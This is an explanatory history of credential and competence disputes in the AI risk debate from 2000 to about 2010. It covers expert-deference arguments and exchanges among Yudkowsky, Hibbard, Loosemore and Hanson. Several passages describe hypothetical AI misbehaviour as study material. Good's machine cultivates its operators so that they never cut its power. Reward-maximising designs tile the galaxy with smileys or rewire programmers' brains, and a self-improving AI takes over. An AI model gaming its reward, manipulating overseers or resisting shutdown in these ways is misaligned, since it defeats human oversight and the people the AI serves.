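# Credential disputes and competence attacks in the debate over AI risk, from 2000 to 2026

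## Why expertise was in dispute, and how an outsider can weigh it

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, unless people design or govern it with care. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, traced the worry to 1863 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), citing the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Hardly anyone worked on the problem for a living until about 2000. From then on, proponents and critics of the claim argued about whether it was true and who was fit to judge it. Critics pointed to the proponents' lack of degrees, papers and working systems. Proponents replied that AI researchers had not studied the problem, or were not able enough to solve it.

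### The claim in its early form

The usual starting point is a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good had sketched the idea in 1959, and lukeprog quotes him as saying then that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good rejected cutting the power as a remedy, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study safeguards.

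An explosion of intelligence is dangerous only if the machine's goals are wrong, so the argument also has to address those goals. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of this part. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would also keep that goal, because an agent whose top goal is X rates every option by how much X will result, and rewriting itself to pursue Y would usually mean less X. A friendly goal would last for the same reason, which is why Bostrom put such weight on the machine's initial goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later named two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The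 instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

The harm comes from that last step. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explained, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", that an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials humans need to survive. They wrote for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers had founded in 2000. They also pointed to a gap in Good's reasoning. Each improvement in AI helps to find the next, but the easiest improvements come first, so the returns may shrink. They expected a fast intelligence explosion but admitted that its rate was hard to estimate.

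### A question without a field

In 2000 nobody had built the kind of self-improving AI under debate, experimented on one or watched one fail. The steps of the argument also fell to different disciplines. Computer scientists could best judge whether software could do AI research as well as a person, but whether self-improvement would speed up or peter out looked more like a question about economic growth. Philosophers had the best claim to expertise on how intelligence relates to goals, and forecasters had no proven method for predicting dates decades ahead. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted help from theoretical computer scientists, neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and social scientists, as well as tools from game theory and computer security. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was a book-length argument over an intelligence explosion between an associate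 professor of economics and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

AI researchers were the nearest thing to an established authority, and many of them had learned to distrust any talk of human-level machines. The field's founders had made such forecasts and been wrong. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (it took forty), and in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty, as *Overly Optimistic AI Claims* records. Funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers called these periods "AI winters". According to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, the phrase dates from a public debate at the field's American conference in 1984, where it described pessimism spreading from researchers to the press, followed by funding cuts and the end of serious research.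 In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, which were specialised AI workstations, collapsed. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reports that researchers adopted labels such as "informatics" and "machine learning" to keep their grants. To someone who had come through this, a warning about superintelligence rested on the same premise as the hype. Good had made the same kind of forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that such forecasts had failed, but answered that this did not guarantee failure for ever. Muehlhauser (2016), by then studying old AI predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, still encountered the objection that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped. The objection is fair when applied to confident dates, but has much less force against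 the claim that such a machine, whenever it came, might have the wrong goals.

### What people said about each other

AI risk had no settled field to appeal to, so the parties often argued about the speaker. A **credential dispute** is about whether someone's degrees, jobs, publications or field entitle them to be believed. For example, critics have held it against Yudkowsky that he never went to university.

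A **competence attack** questions a person's ability or knowledge, whatever their credentials. Yudkowsky (2006) made one that applied broadly, including to professors of AI, when he wrote in a draft book chapter that the greatest danger of AI "is that people conclude too early that they understand it".

An **attack on track record** criticizes a person's earlier judgments. For example, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that very high confidence in a fast explosion was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it still had significant gaps.

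A **motive attack** explains a belief by what the believer stands to gain. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that terms like "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests.

Answering one of these four charges usually doesn't answer another. A doctorate doesn't rebut a charge of financial interest, for example, and someone with no financial interest may still be incompetent. None of the charges shows that an argument is wrong, but facts about the speaker can be good evidence for a reader who cannot check the argument.

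### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote the standard treatment of that reader's problem. In *Experts* (2001), he asked how someone who remains a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people able to rate the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

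He divided the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can check, and exoteric ones, which anybody can. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, but a novice can still watch the exchange. If one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though a polished debater can give the same impression without it. The early AI risk argument was unusual because it used almost no technical vocabulary. Lay readers could follow every step and easily overlook the esoteric part, which was how hard it is to make real software improve itself.

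Counting heads is less informative than it seems. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and then Y turns out to believe it too. Goldman showed that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's blind follower accepts the guru's claim whether it is true or false, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a partial follower who goes along with the guru 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. This weakens arguments from headcounts on both sides of the AI dispute. Early believers had often learned the argument from the same few writers, and sceptical researchers often drew their scepticism from the same two AI winters.

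Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, in which established experts vouch that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning in 2005 was good evidence that its holder could build learning systems, but no examiner had vouched for anyone's judgment about superintelligence.

To show how interests can bias experts, he cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worried more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because the other experts a novice might consult will share it. Here too, both camps had conflicts of interest. The Singularity Institute depended on donations from people who believed in the danger, and AI researchers had grants and reputations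 that depended on the field's standing.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later be one that anyone can verify. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. The central claim about AI risk can't be tested this way, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whom to trust. Outsiders can still look at smaller predictions made along the way, but whether experts did better on those is a separate empirical question.

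### Deciding who the experts are

Goldman's novice starts with two recognised candidates, but the AI dispute was partly about who should be recognised as an expert. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to its results. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's language to discuss the work with practitioners without being able to do it. Collins had acquired interactional expertise himself through years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. Contributory expertise does not require a certificate. Collins and Evans discussed the sheep farmers of Cumbria, who after the Chernobyl fallout knew things about local grazing that government scientists did not. AI researchers had contributory expertise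 in AI, and a well-read outsider might have interactional expertise in it. But AI risk had hardly any body of results to contribute to in 2000, so it is doubtful that anyone then had contributory expertise in it.

Another sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for efforts to draw the line between science and non-science, and so decide who gets heard. He described how the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when his rivals were clergymen, and its purely theoretical character when they were engineers. An AI researcher who dismisses a worry as science fiction is doing boundary work, as is someone who defends the worry by defining the problem so that experience with existing AI systems doesn't count. Gieryn's idea helps readers notice these efforts, but a person with an interest in where the line goes may still have drawn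 it correctly.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes epistemic trespassers as people with expertise in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack it. His opening case is Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. The harder cases involve what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. AI risk fits that description closely, so nearly everyone with a confident opinion on it was trespassing somewhere, including computer scientists and philosophers, who trespassed on each other's fields.

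Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might give: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, the evidence from their own field is already conclusive, or their skills carry over. He thinks each is seldom available. As an example of skills carrying over, he cites an experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But research on transfer between fields finds many obstacles, and people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. He advises trespassers to learn the other field or to hold back from confident answers, perhaps by making only conditional claims such as "if they are right about p, then q". Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think the defence from relevant skills and evidence succeeds more often than most philosophers allow, but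 they add that the trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer.

### When the argument replaces the speaker

All of this concerns the people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman from 2024, describes the alternative, which is to assess the issue oneself, and calls it extremely unpromising for a novice, given the edge that experts have from their training. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. In December 2007 he published a short essay, "Argument Screens Off Authority", in which he treated the matter as one of conditional independence:

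P(claim | argument, authority) = P(claim | argument).

Yudkowsky's illustration was a slippery sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slipperiness at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky thought that truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and a reader who already has the argument no longer needs that evidence.

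The equality fails when an expert's judgment draws on relevant knowledge that the argument doesn't include. Yudkowsky himself noted that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that some steps rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He also required a reader with enough technical ability to follow the argument. These exceptions matter a good deal for AI risk because the early case was verbal, and few of its steps could be checked like algebra. A programmer's feeling that self-improving software would stall might have come from years of watching programs stall, and might never have appeared in print as an argument.

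Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose that an argument is, at the outset, as likely to be sound as unsound. An expert endorses 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. A lay reader accepts 70% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, and makes mistakes independently of the expert's. If the lay reader accepts the argument, the probability that it is sound is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 58%.

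If the expert then endorses it as well, the probability becomes

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.56 / 0.66 = 85%.

A skilled reader, who accepts 95% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, has much less to learn. The last column gives the result when the expert rejects an argument the reader has accepted.

| Reader who accepts the argument | Before hearing the expert | Expert endorses it | Expert rejects it |
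| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay reader | 58% | 85% | 26% |
| Skilled reader | 95% | 99% | 83% |

Strictly, the expert is not screened off in either row. The endorsement multiplies the odds by four for both readers, and the skilled reader simply has little doubt left for it to remove. Only a reader who never erred could ignore the expert completely. (An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so these are not probabilities of the claim itself.)

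The table also depends on the assumption that the expert and the lay reader err independently. If they make the same mistakes, the expert's endorsement is weaker evidence than the table shows, and an expert who merely echoed the reader would leave the figure at 58%.

The rejection column is closest to the early AI dispute, in which some outsiders found the argument convincing, many AI researchers did not, and the two sides disagreed about the table's inputs. Credential disputes are often about whether the expert's 80 and 20 hold outside the expert's own field. At 50 and 50, the verdict would carry no information. People who make competence attacks are often claiming that someone belongs in the top row but believes they are in the bottom one. Such a reader stays at 83% after the expert's rejection when the right figure is 26%, and may be unable to notice the mistake themselves.

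## 2000 to 2009: an institute without academic credentials argues with AI researchers

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the aim of building a superhuman AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed most of its ideas, was twenty and had attended neither high school nor college. He had taught himself from books, and his title of Research Fellow came from his own institute. In 2001 he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal for Friendly AI, the institute's term for AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. He at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible, but within a few years he came to see haste as the danger.

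The subject had no journal, so people argued about it on mailing lists. The Extropians list served transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve the human condition. Yudkowsky ran SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", his label for the strangest ideas about the future. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran a third list for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most intellectual tasks a human can. Anyone could post, and people soon began discussing the quality of the posters. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed on the Extropians list that a small group start pointing out stupid posts, under the ironic name "Committee on Un-Extropian Activities". The members would openly declare "that we think we really are that good", and critics could attack them for it.

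### A machine rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard was one of the few people with a university post who argued with the institute at length. He was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software for visualizing scientific data, so AI was not his main field either. In 2001 he published an article on superintelligent machines in *ACM SIGGRAPH Computer Graphics*. He thought laws restraining a machine's behaviour would fail, and that machines should instead have emotions, above all "unconditional love for all humans".

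The design used reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour increases it. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more complex machines as a reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The more complex machines would also learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and would use the predictions as values.

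The argument began in May 2003, when Hibbard (2003) criticized the institute's design in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He objected that it ignored politics, left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, and did not specify what values would guide an AI before it became superintelligent. He also thought it relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, conceding that the theory was incomplete and that this was "alarming". In response to the objection about Bayesian reasoning, he compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard answered that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning and had said only that Bayesian reasoning was not enough.

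At the end of the month Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's proposal. An AI rewarded for happy faces, voices and bodies, Yudkowsky wrote in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, could satisfy that goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work while the AI lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight, so no test on a weak version would reveal the fault. Hibbard replied that any real intelligence builds a model of the world and connects its simple values to richer ones. A baby, he wrote, first loves warmth, milk and smiles, and later loves its mother. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

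In 2006 Yudkowsky posted a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Nick Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of technical failure, this time using smiley faces instead of mannequins to illustrate the problem. If a superintelligence had a smile recognizer hard-wired into it, he asked, would the galaxy "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces"? A molecular smiley takes far less matter than a person, so if the recognizer accepts both, a machine built to produce as many smiles as possible will make smileys.

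The chapter also included a story about a US Army neural network (a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units). Researchers trained it to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to spot cloudy days instead, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather. The story may be a legend, but programs do make this kind of mistake.

Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never suggested using the Army's kind of network, and that a recognizer built in an age of superintelligence would "certainly not be fooled". Two days later he asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning would fail at intelligence or at friendliness. Hibbard argued that the Army's tank network had failed at intelligence. The smiley story, however, required an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006),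 he called these "obvious contradictory assumptions".

### Knowing what people meant

In his best answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person, since the two are different patterns of pixels that an equality test would separate. He argued that the question was which of them the superintelligence would count as a good example, and that the picture itself doesn't contain that information.

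He worked through a small case in which an AI learns from fifteen labelled examples, becomes superintelligent, and then encounters eighteen new things. He compared two ways of sorting the new things, which correspond roughly to the two rules below.

| What the AI sees | Rule A: a smiling person | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 human smiles in training | good | good |
| 12 animals and vehicles in training | not good | not good |
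| 2 new human smiles | good | good |
| 3 molecular smileys | not good | good |
| 13 other new things, such as dogs and galaxies | not good | not good |

Both rules get all fifteen training examples right. There are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to sort eighteen new things into good and not good, and the training labels alone rule out none of them. Which one a learning program produces depends on which rules its design favors, and the people who chose the examples may favor different rules.

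A formula shows why extra intelligence doesn't help. An agent of this kind takes the action with the highest expected reward:

expected reward of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × R(outcome).

A more intelligent agent has a better P, so it predicts more accurately what each action will lead to. R is the reward for each outcome, and in Hibbard's 2001 design engineers fix it in advance. What the designers wanted is a fact about the world, so it belongs in P. The agent could therefore know that they wanted smiling people and still make smileys, because R is higher for smileys. Yudkowsky had already made this point in a message of 6 June. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

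I think this disposes of the charge of contradiction.

 

Hibbard's 2001 text also counts against his later defence, which introduced the idea of a superhuman recognizer of happiness. In the 2001 text, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognize happiness, and engineers then hard-wire the result.

Hibbard's other defence, that by 2004 he had replaced the fixed recognizer with two processes that kept learning, was better. One would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward, and the other would learn behaviour that made those humans happy. On 15 June he argued that an AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn the human consensus, and that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. The machine would thus apply its understanding to R itself. Yudkowsky objected that the galaxy might now fill up with tiny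 speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", because the new design needs its own rule for what counts as a human agreeing.

Yudkowsky had shown that such a system could fail, but not that it would. Hibbard asked him for a general proof, or at least a stronger test case. He proposed an AI that would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human, use people's average happiness so that it would not be rewarded simply for increasing the population, and model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky called this "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and said he needed to move on. Hibbard was also right that reinforcement learning is the name of a problem that many different algorithms might solve, so a fault in one neural network does not rule out reinforcement learning.

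The argument resumed six years later, in calmer terms, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012), after Luke Muehlhauser had become the institute's executive director. Hibbard still held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard now accepted that rewards sent from outside were a poor model of an agent's goals, and he had written a paper on agents whose goals refer to their own model of the world. He thought that no way of combining human values was perfect, but that a range of ways were adequate and would rule out extinction. Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could define even "human" precisely enough. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution, and by then the two disagreed mainly about how hard the problem was.

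### The charges of incompetence

Both men mixed this argument with remarks about each other. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had not "yet understood the problem", and added that most AI academics had trouble understanding AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky's motives, writing that he was "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth". He also attacked Yudkowsky's competence, saying that he had confused reinforcement learning with one type of neural network, a claim that readers could check against the chapter.

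Hibbard never mentioned Yudkowsky's lack of a degree in these messages, but he did appeal to authority by listing respected researchers who used reinforcement learning, including Hutter, Shane Legg and Eric Baum. Yudkowsky had chosen to criticize Hibbard partly because of a credential. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he felt he couldn't hold researchers to things they had said in conversation or written hastily in an email. Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called "a peer-reviewed AI journal", though it was a computer graphics publication, so Yudkowsky used him as the example for everyone who had made the same mistake informally. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal.

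### Loosemore and the limits of proof

Richard Loosemore, who had worked among British psychologists who study reasoning, raised a different objection, to the institute's hope of guaranteeing that an AI would be friendly. His earlier posts on SL4 had caused confusion, which he tried to clear up in September 2005 with *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a reply to Yudkowsky. He set out the full argument a year later in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

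Loosemore used "complex system" to mean one with many simple parts that interact and adapt. The overall behaviour of such a system often shows regularities that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Some shapes travel across the grid, and others, called "glider guns", produce them. Loosemore doubted that any equation would ever derive the complete set of such shapes from the rules. He argued that an AI that learned its own concepts from the world would very probably be a complex system too. Its designer might give the parts Bayesian rules and get quite different behaviour from the whole. He concluded that an absolute guarantee of friendliness was impossible, although weaker indications might be possible.

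Yudkowsky had offered to take any three subtleties of intelligence and show how Bayesian theory would handle them "given infinite computing power". Loosemore replied that astronomers who followed Ptolemy could have said the same about epicycles, the circles upon circles they used to describe the planets. With enough circles they could fit any motion and still have the wrong mechanism. Loosemore was right that we can't predict how a finite machine will behave from how an ideal one with infinite computing power would. But his argument was an analogy rather than a proof, and he admitted that "it might not be the case". Programmers often prove things about particular programs, even though no method works for every program, so a designer might still find an AI simple enough to prove things about. Hibbard shared Loosemore's doubt and thought that making an AI "more likely" to be friendly was about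 the best anyone could do.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also argued about psychology. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and many rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible. Loosemore suggested that in ordinary conversation people would take "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist. Yudkowsky answered in August 2006 that experimenters had ruled this out long ago, and told him to read the literature. Loosemore protested that his real point was that the mental habits behind such errors might be essential to a working mind. He named psychologists he had discussed these questions with, and others he thought would take his side.

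Yudkowsky, who had no degree, was citing the mainstream literature, while Loosemore was citing people he knew. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no work on heuristics and biases (the study of mental shortcuts and the errors they cause), and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed. But he had checked only two names, and Loosemore's list also included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who do study human judgment. None of this addressed whether anyone could guarantee a friendly AI. By the end of the month Loosemore could no longer post to SL4.

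Years later Loosemore took up Hibbard's side of the smiley argument. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* proposed giving an AI checking code that would make it ask its programmers before doing anything they might not have intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and called it a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore pointed out that an AI which has to ask first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. His objection to the example is fair, but someone still has to specify which actions need permission and what counts as getting it.

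Loosemore blamed the scenario on one type of design, a logical machine with a single explicit goal and no capacity to doubt its own conclusions. He preferred a system in which many weak constraints pull against one another, as he believed they do in the brain. He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, while about seven billion of the other type, human beings, already existed. Humans show that a mind can be flexible and sensitive to context, but many of them understand exactly what others want and ignore it.

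### "Above-Average AI Scientists"

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, published in September 2008, Yudkowsky described a lunch at one of the first AGI conferences with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better credentials and more experience than Yudkowsky, and probably at least three times his salary. After Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist. He realized then that "there was no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project.

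The creationist was an extreme case. Yudkowsky placed the typical person at an AGI conference one level above the typical person at a mainstream AI conference he had attended. He placed both well below the leading figures of mainstream AI, such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. He made exceptions, including the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

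Yudkowsky explained the pattern as a selection effect. In the early days, he argued, a researcher like McCarthy would attempt general AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 the best researchers did know, and they worked on problems they could solve. The people left in AGI were mostly those who had failed to see the difficulty, so Yudkowsky didn't panic when a project promised general intelligence within five years. He still feared the researchers as a group, because they could combine their lucky successes without understanding them. He also warned that a breakthrough might bring "Norvig-class minds" into the field, and that nobody should then judge the newcomers by the people he had met. In 2001 *Creating Friendly AI* had offered the opposite assumption as reassurance, that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers.

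This is weak evidence. The anecdote concerns one unnamed man, and the ranking depends on Yudkowsky's ability to judge intelligence by impression. He wrote that readers needed to be at a sufficient level themselves to see the difference, so any disagreement could be attributed to the reader's own limits. In the comments, Yudkowsky reported the economist Robin Hanson's objection that the people with the biggest reputations might seem the most intelligent to him only because he judged intelligence by the same cues as everyone else. Yudkowsky doubted this, and said he was only making gross distinctions. He asked whether anyone believed that a creationist could reliably build a mind from scratch. One commenter strongly agreed that it was possible, and another listed major thinkers with apparently irrational religious views, including Thomas Bayes.

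The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay had teased for trying to program a thinking machine at the age of twelve, suggested that the AGI researchers might not be as stupid as they seemed, since they were at least building systems and might succeed at something. Another commenter proposed a formula for ability:

intelligence × precision / (self-estimate of precision).

He thought Yudkowsky would score high on intelligence and low on the whole.

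The selection argument is more interesting than the anecdote, but it also applies to the institute. Nobody had to pass a test before working on Friendly AI, and that problem was at least as likely to attract people who underestimated it. Yudkowsky partly admitted this when he wrote that, in his youth, comparing himself with AGI researchers had left him "way too impressed with myself".

The science journalist John Horgan judged Yudkowsky by much the same standard. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan named him and Francis Collins as examples of smart people who believe preposterous things. Collins, a geneticist who directed the National Institutes of Health, believes that Jesus rose from the dead. His career shows that one odd belief may reveal little about a person's other work. Horgan had interviewed Yudkowsky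 in 2008, and admitted that the interview went badly because of an assumption Horgan himself had made.

### Hanson's economic objection

Yudkowsky's low opinion of ordinary researchers mattered most if AI would come from a few deep insights. One commenter on the essay expected it to come instead from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, in which case fifty competent people could be worth more than one genius. Hanson, a former AI researcher, made a much fuller case for gradual progress later that autumn. He and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world.

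Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor hearing a pitch from UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make still better tools, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The possible gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so Hanson asked what could convince anyone that the chance was even that large. Companies routinely use tools to improve tools, and the gains normally run out or spread to competitors through trade and copying. Hanson was willing to believe that AI would make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small team could keep the growth to itself.

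Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something comparable to the invention of animal brains or human brains. He thought a self-improving AI met that standard, because every earlier tool had left the human brain that designed it unchanged. Hanson replied that intelligence probably depends on a large stock of knowledge and many small innovations, which no team could produce alone. They mainly disagreed about how much of intelligence lies in a few general principles, and in 2008 neither could point to an experiment that would settle it.

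Hanson also appealed to expert opinion. He estimated that Yudkowsky expected roughly sixty doublings in about a week, and said this was far more growth than most AI researchers or growth economists would predict. A commenter on "Above-Average AI Scientists" had already complained that Yudkowsky asked how celebrated AI researchers could know that human-level AI was a long way off, yet trusted himself to tell from a few minutes' chat that someone could never contribute to it. Yudkowsky had reason to doubt any experts who had never considered the argument for self-improvement. But growth economists knew how rarely anything has grown that fast, even if they had never heard of Friendly AI.

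### The question of who would own the machines

If Hanson was right, many organizations would have powerful AI at about the same time, and people would need to decide whose interests it served. Hibbard had raised that question in 2003. He expected the most powerful AIs to run "on the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations". Corporations would design them to seek profit, and governments would design them to seek military and political power. He thought an idealistic inventor couldn't prevent this, because organizations would buy the inventor's ideas or governments would seize them. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development.

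Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as well give it fair ones, and without that knowledge they would lose control of it, whatever they had wanted. He listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that there would be no sudden takeoff, and rejected them all. Hibbard denied holding several of them. Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky's reply supports this, since he wrote that he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics" if AI could not rapidly improve itself.

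The rest of Yudkowsky's reply depended on a judgment about competence. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of building a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "so small and mean". He thought people with selfish aims would lack the understanding to build anything more than "a thermostat AI", unless they had enough computing power to stumble into a disaster. He was expecting a person who understood minds well enough to build one to treat people well. This resembles the inference he would not accept from Hibbard, who expected a machine that understood people well to treat them well. Because Yudkowsky judged selfish people incapable, he did not need to say what anyone should do if a selfish person had the skill.

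The institute asked Hibbard for a draft regulation, and he wrote one. But Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and Hibbard concluded that the institute held the public in contempt. In their 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser told Hibbard that he was very worried about AI built to serve a narrow group, and that he wasn't sure whether the technical or the political problem was harder. Muehlhauser still doubted that the public could make wise decisions about AI. Hibbard answered that the movements for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control had achieved some success.

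## 2010 to 2016: critics and a funder ask for papers, endorsements and results

By 2010 the institute's supporters were gathering on Less Wrong, a forum built around Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. The essays, known as the Sequences, ran to more than a million words, and supporters often told doubters to read them. That year a reader of the forum and a former colleague of Yudkowsky's both asked for something shorter that an outsider could check.

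### The burden of proof

The reader was Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu. He asked why he should believe the institute rather than someone like the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who knew the same ideas and seemed unworried. Yudkowsky asked whether Kruel had read his essays on quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky offered as evidence of how well he reasoned. He said that anyone who had read enough would notice that Stross was not in the institute's league. Another reader objected that Stross was the easiest name to dismiss. Peter Norvig had far better credentials than anyone at the institute and, by this reader's account, thought work on AGI should wait for another couple of decades of progress.

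Someone else pointed out that a long chain of reasoning is fragile even if each link is strong. If an argument has ten independent steps, and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that they all hold is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Yudkowsky replied that his positive case was short: most possible minds are not friendly, and most of the obvious ways to build a friendly one fail. The long essays were meant to answer counterarguments. That reply is fair as far as it goes, since a million words of rebuttal don't make the case itself long. But he admitted that one part of the case, about self-improvement, was complicated, and Hanson had spent the autumn of 2008 disputing that part.

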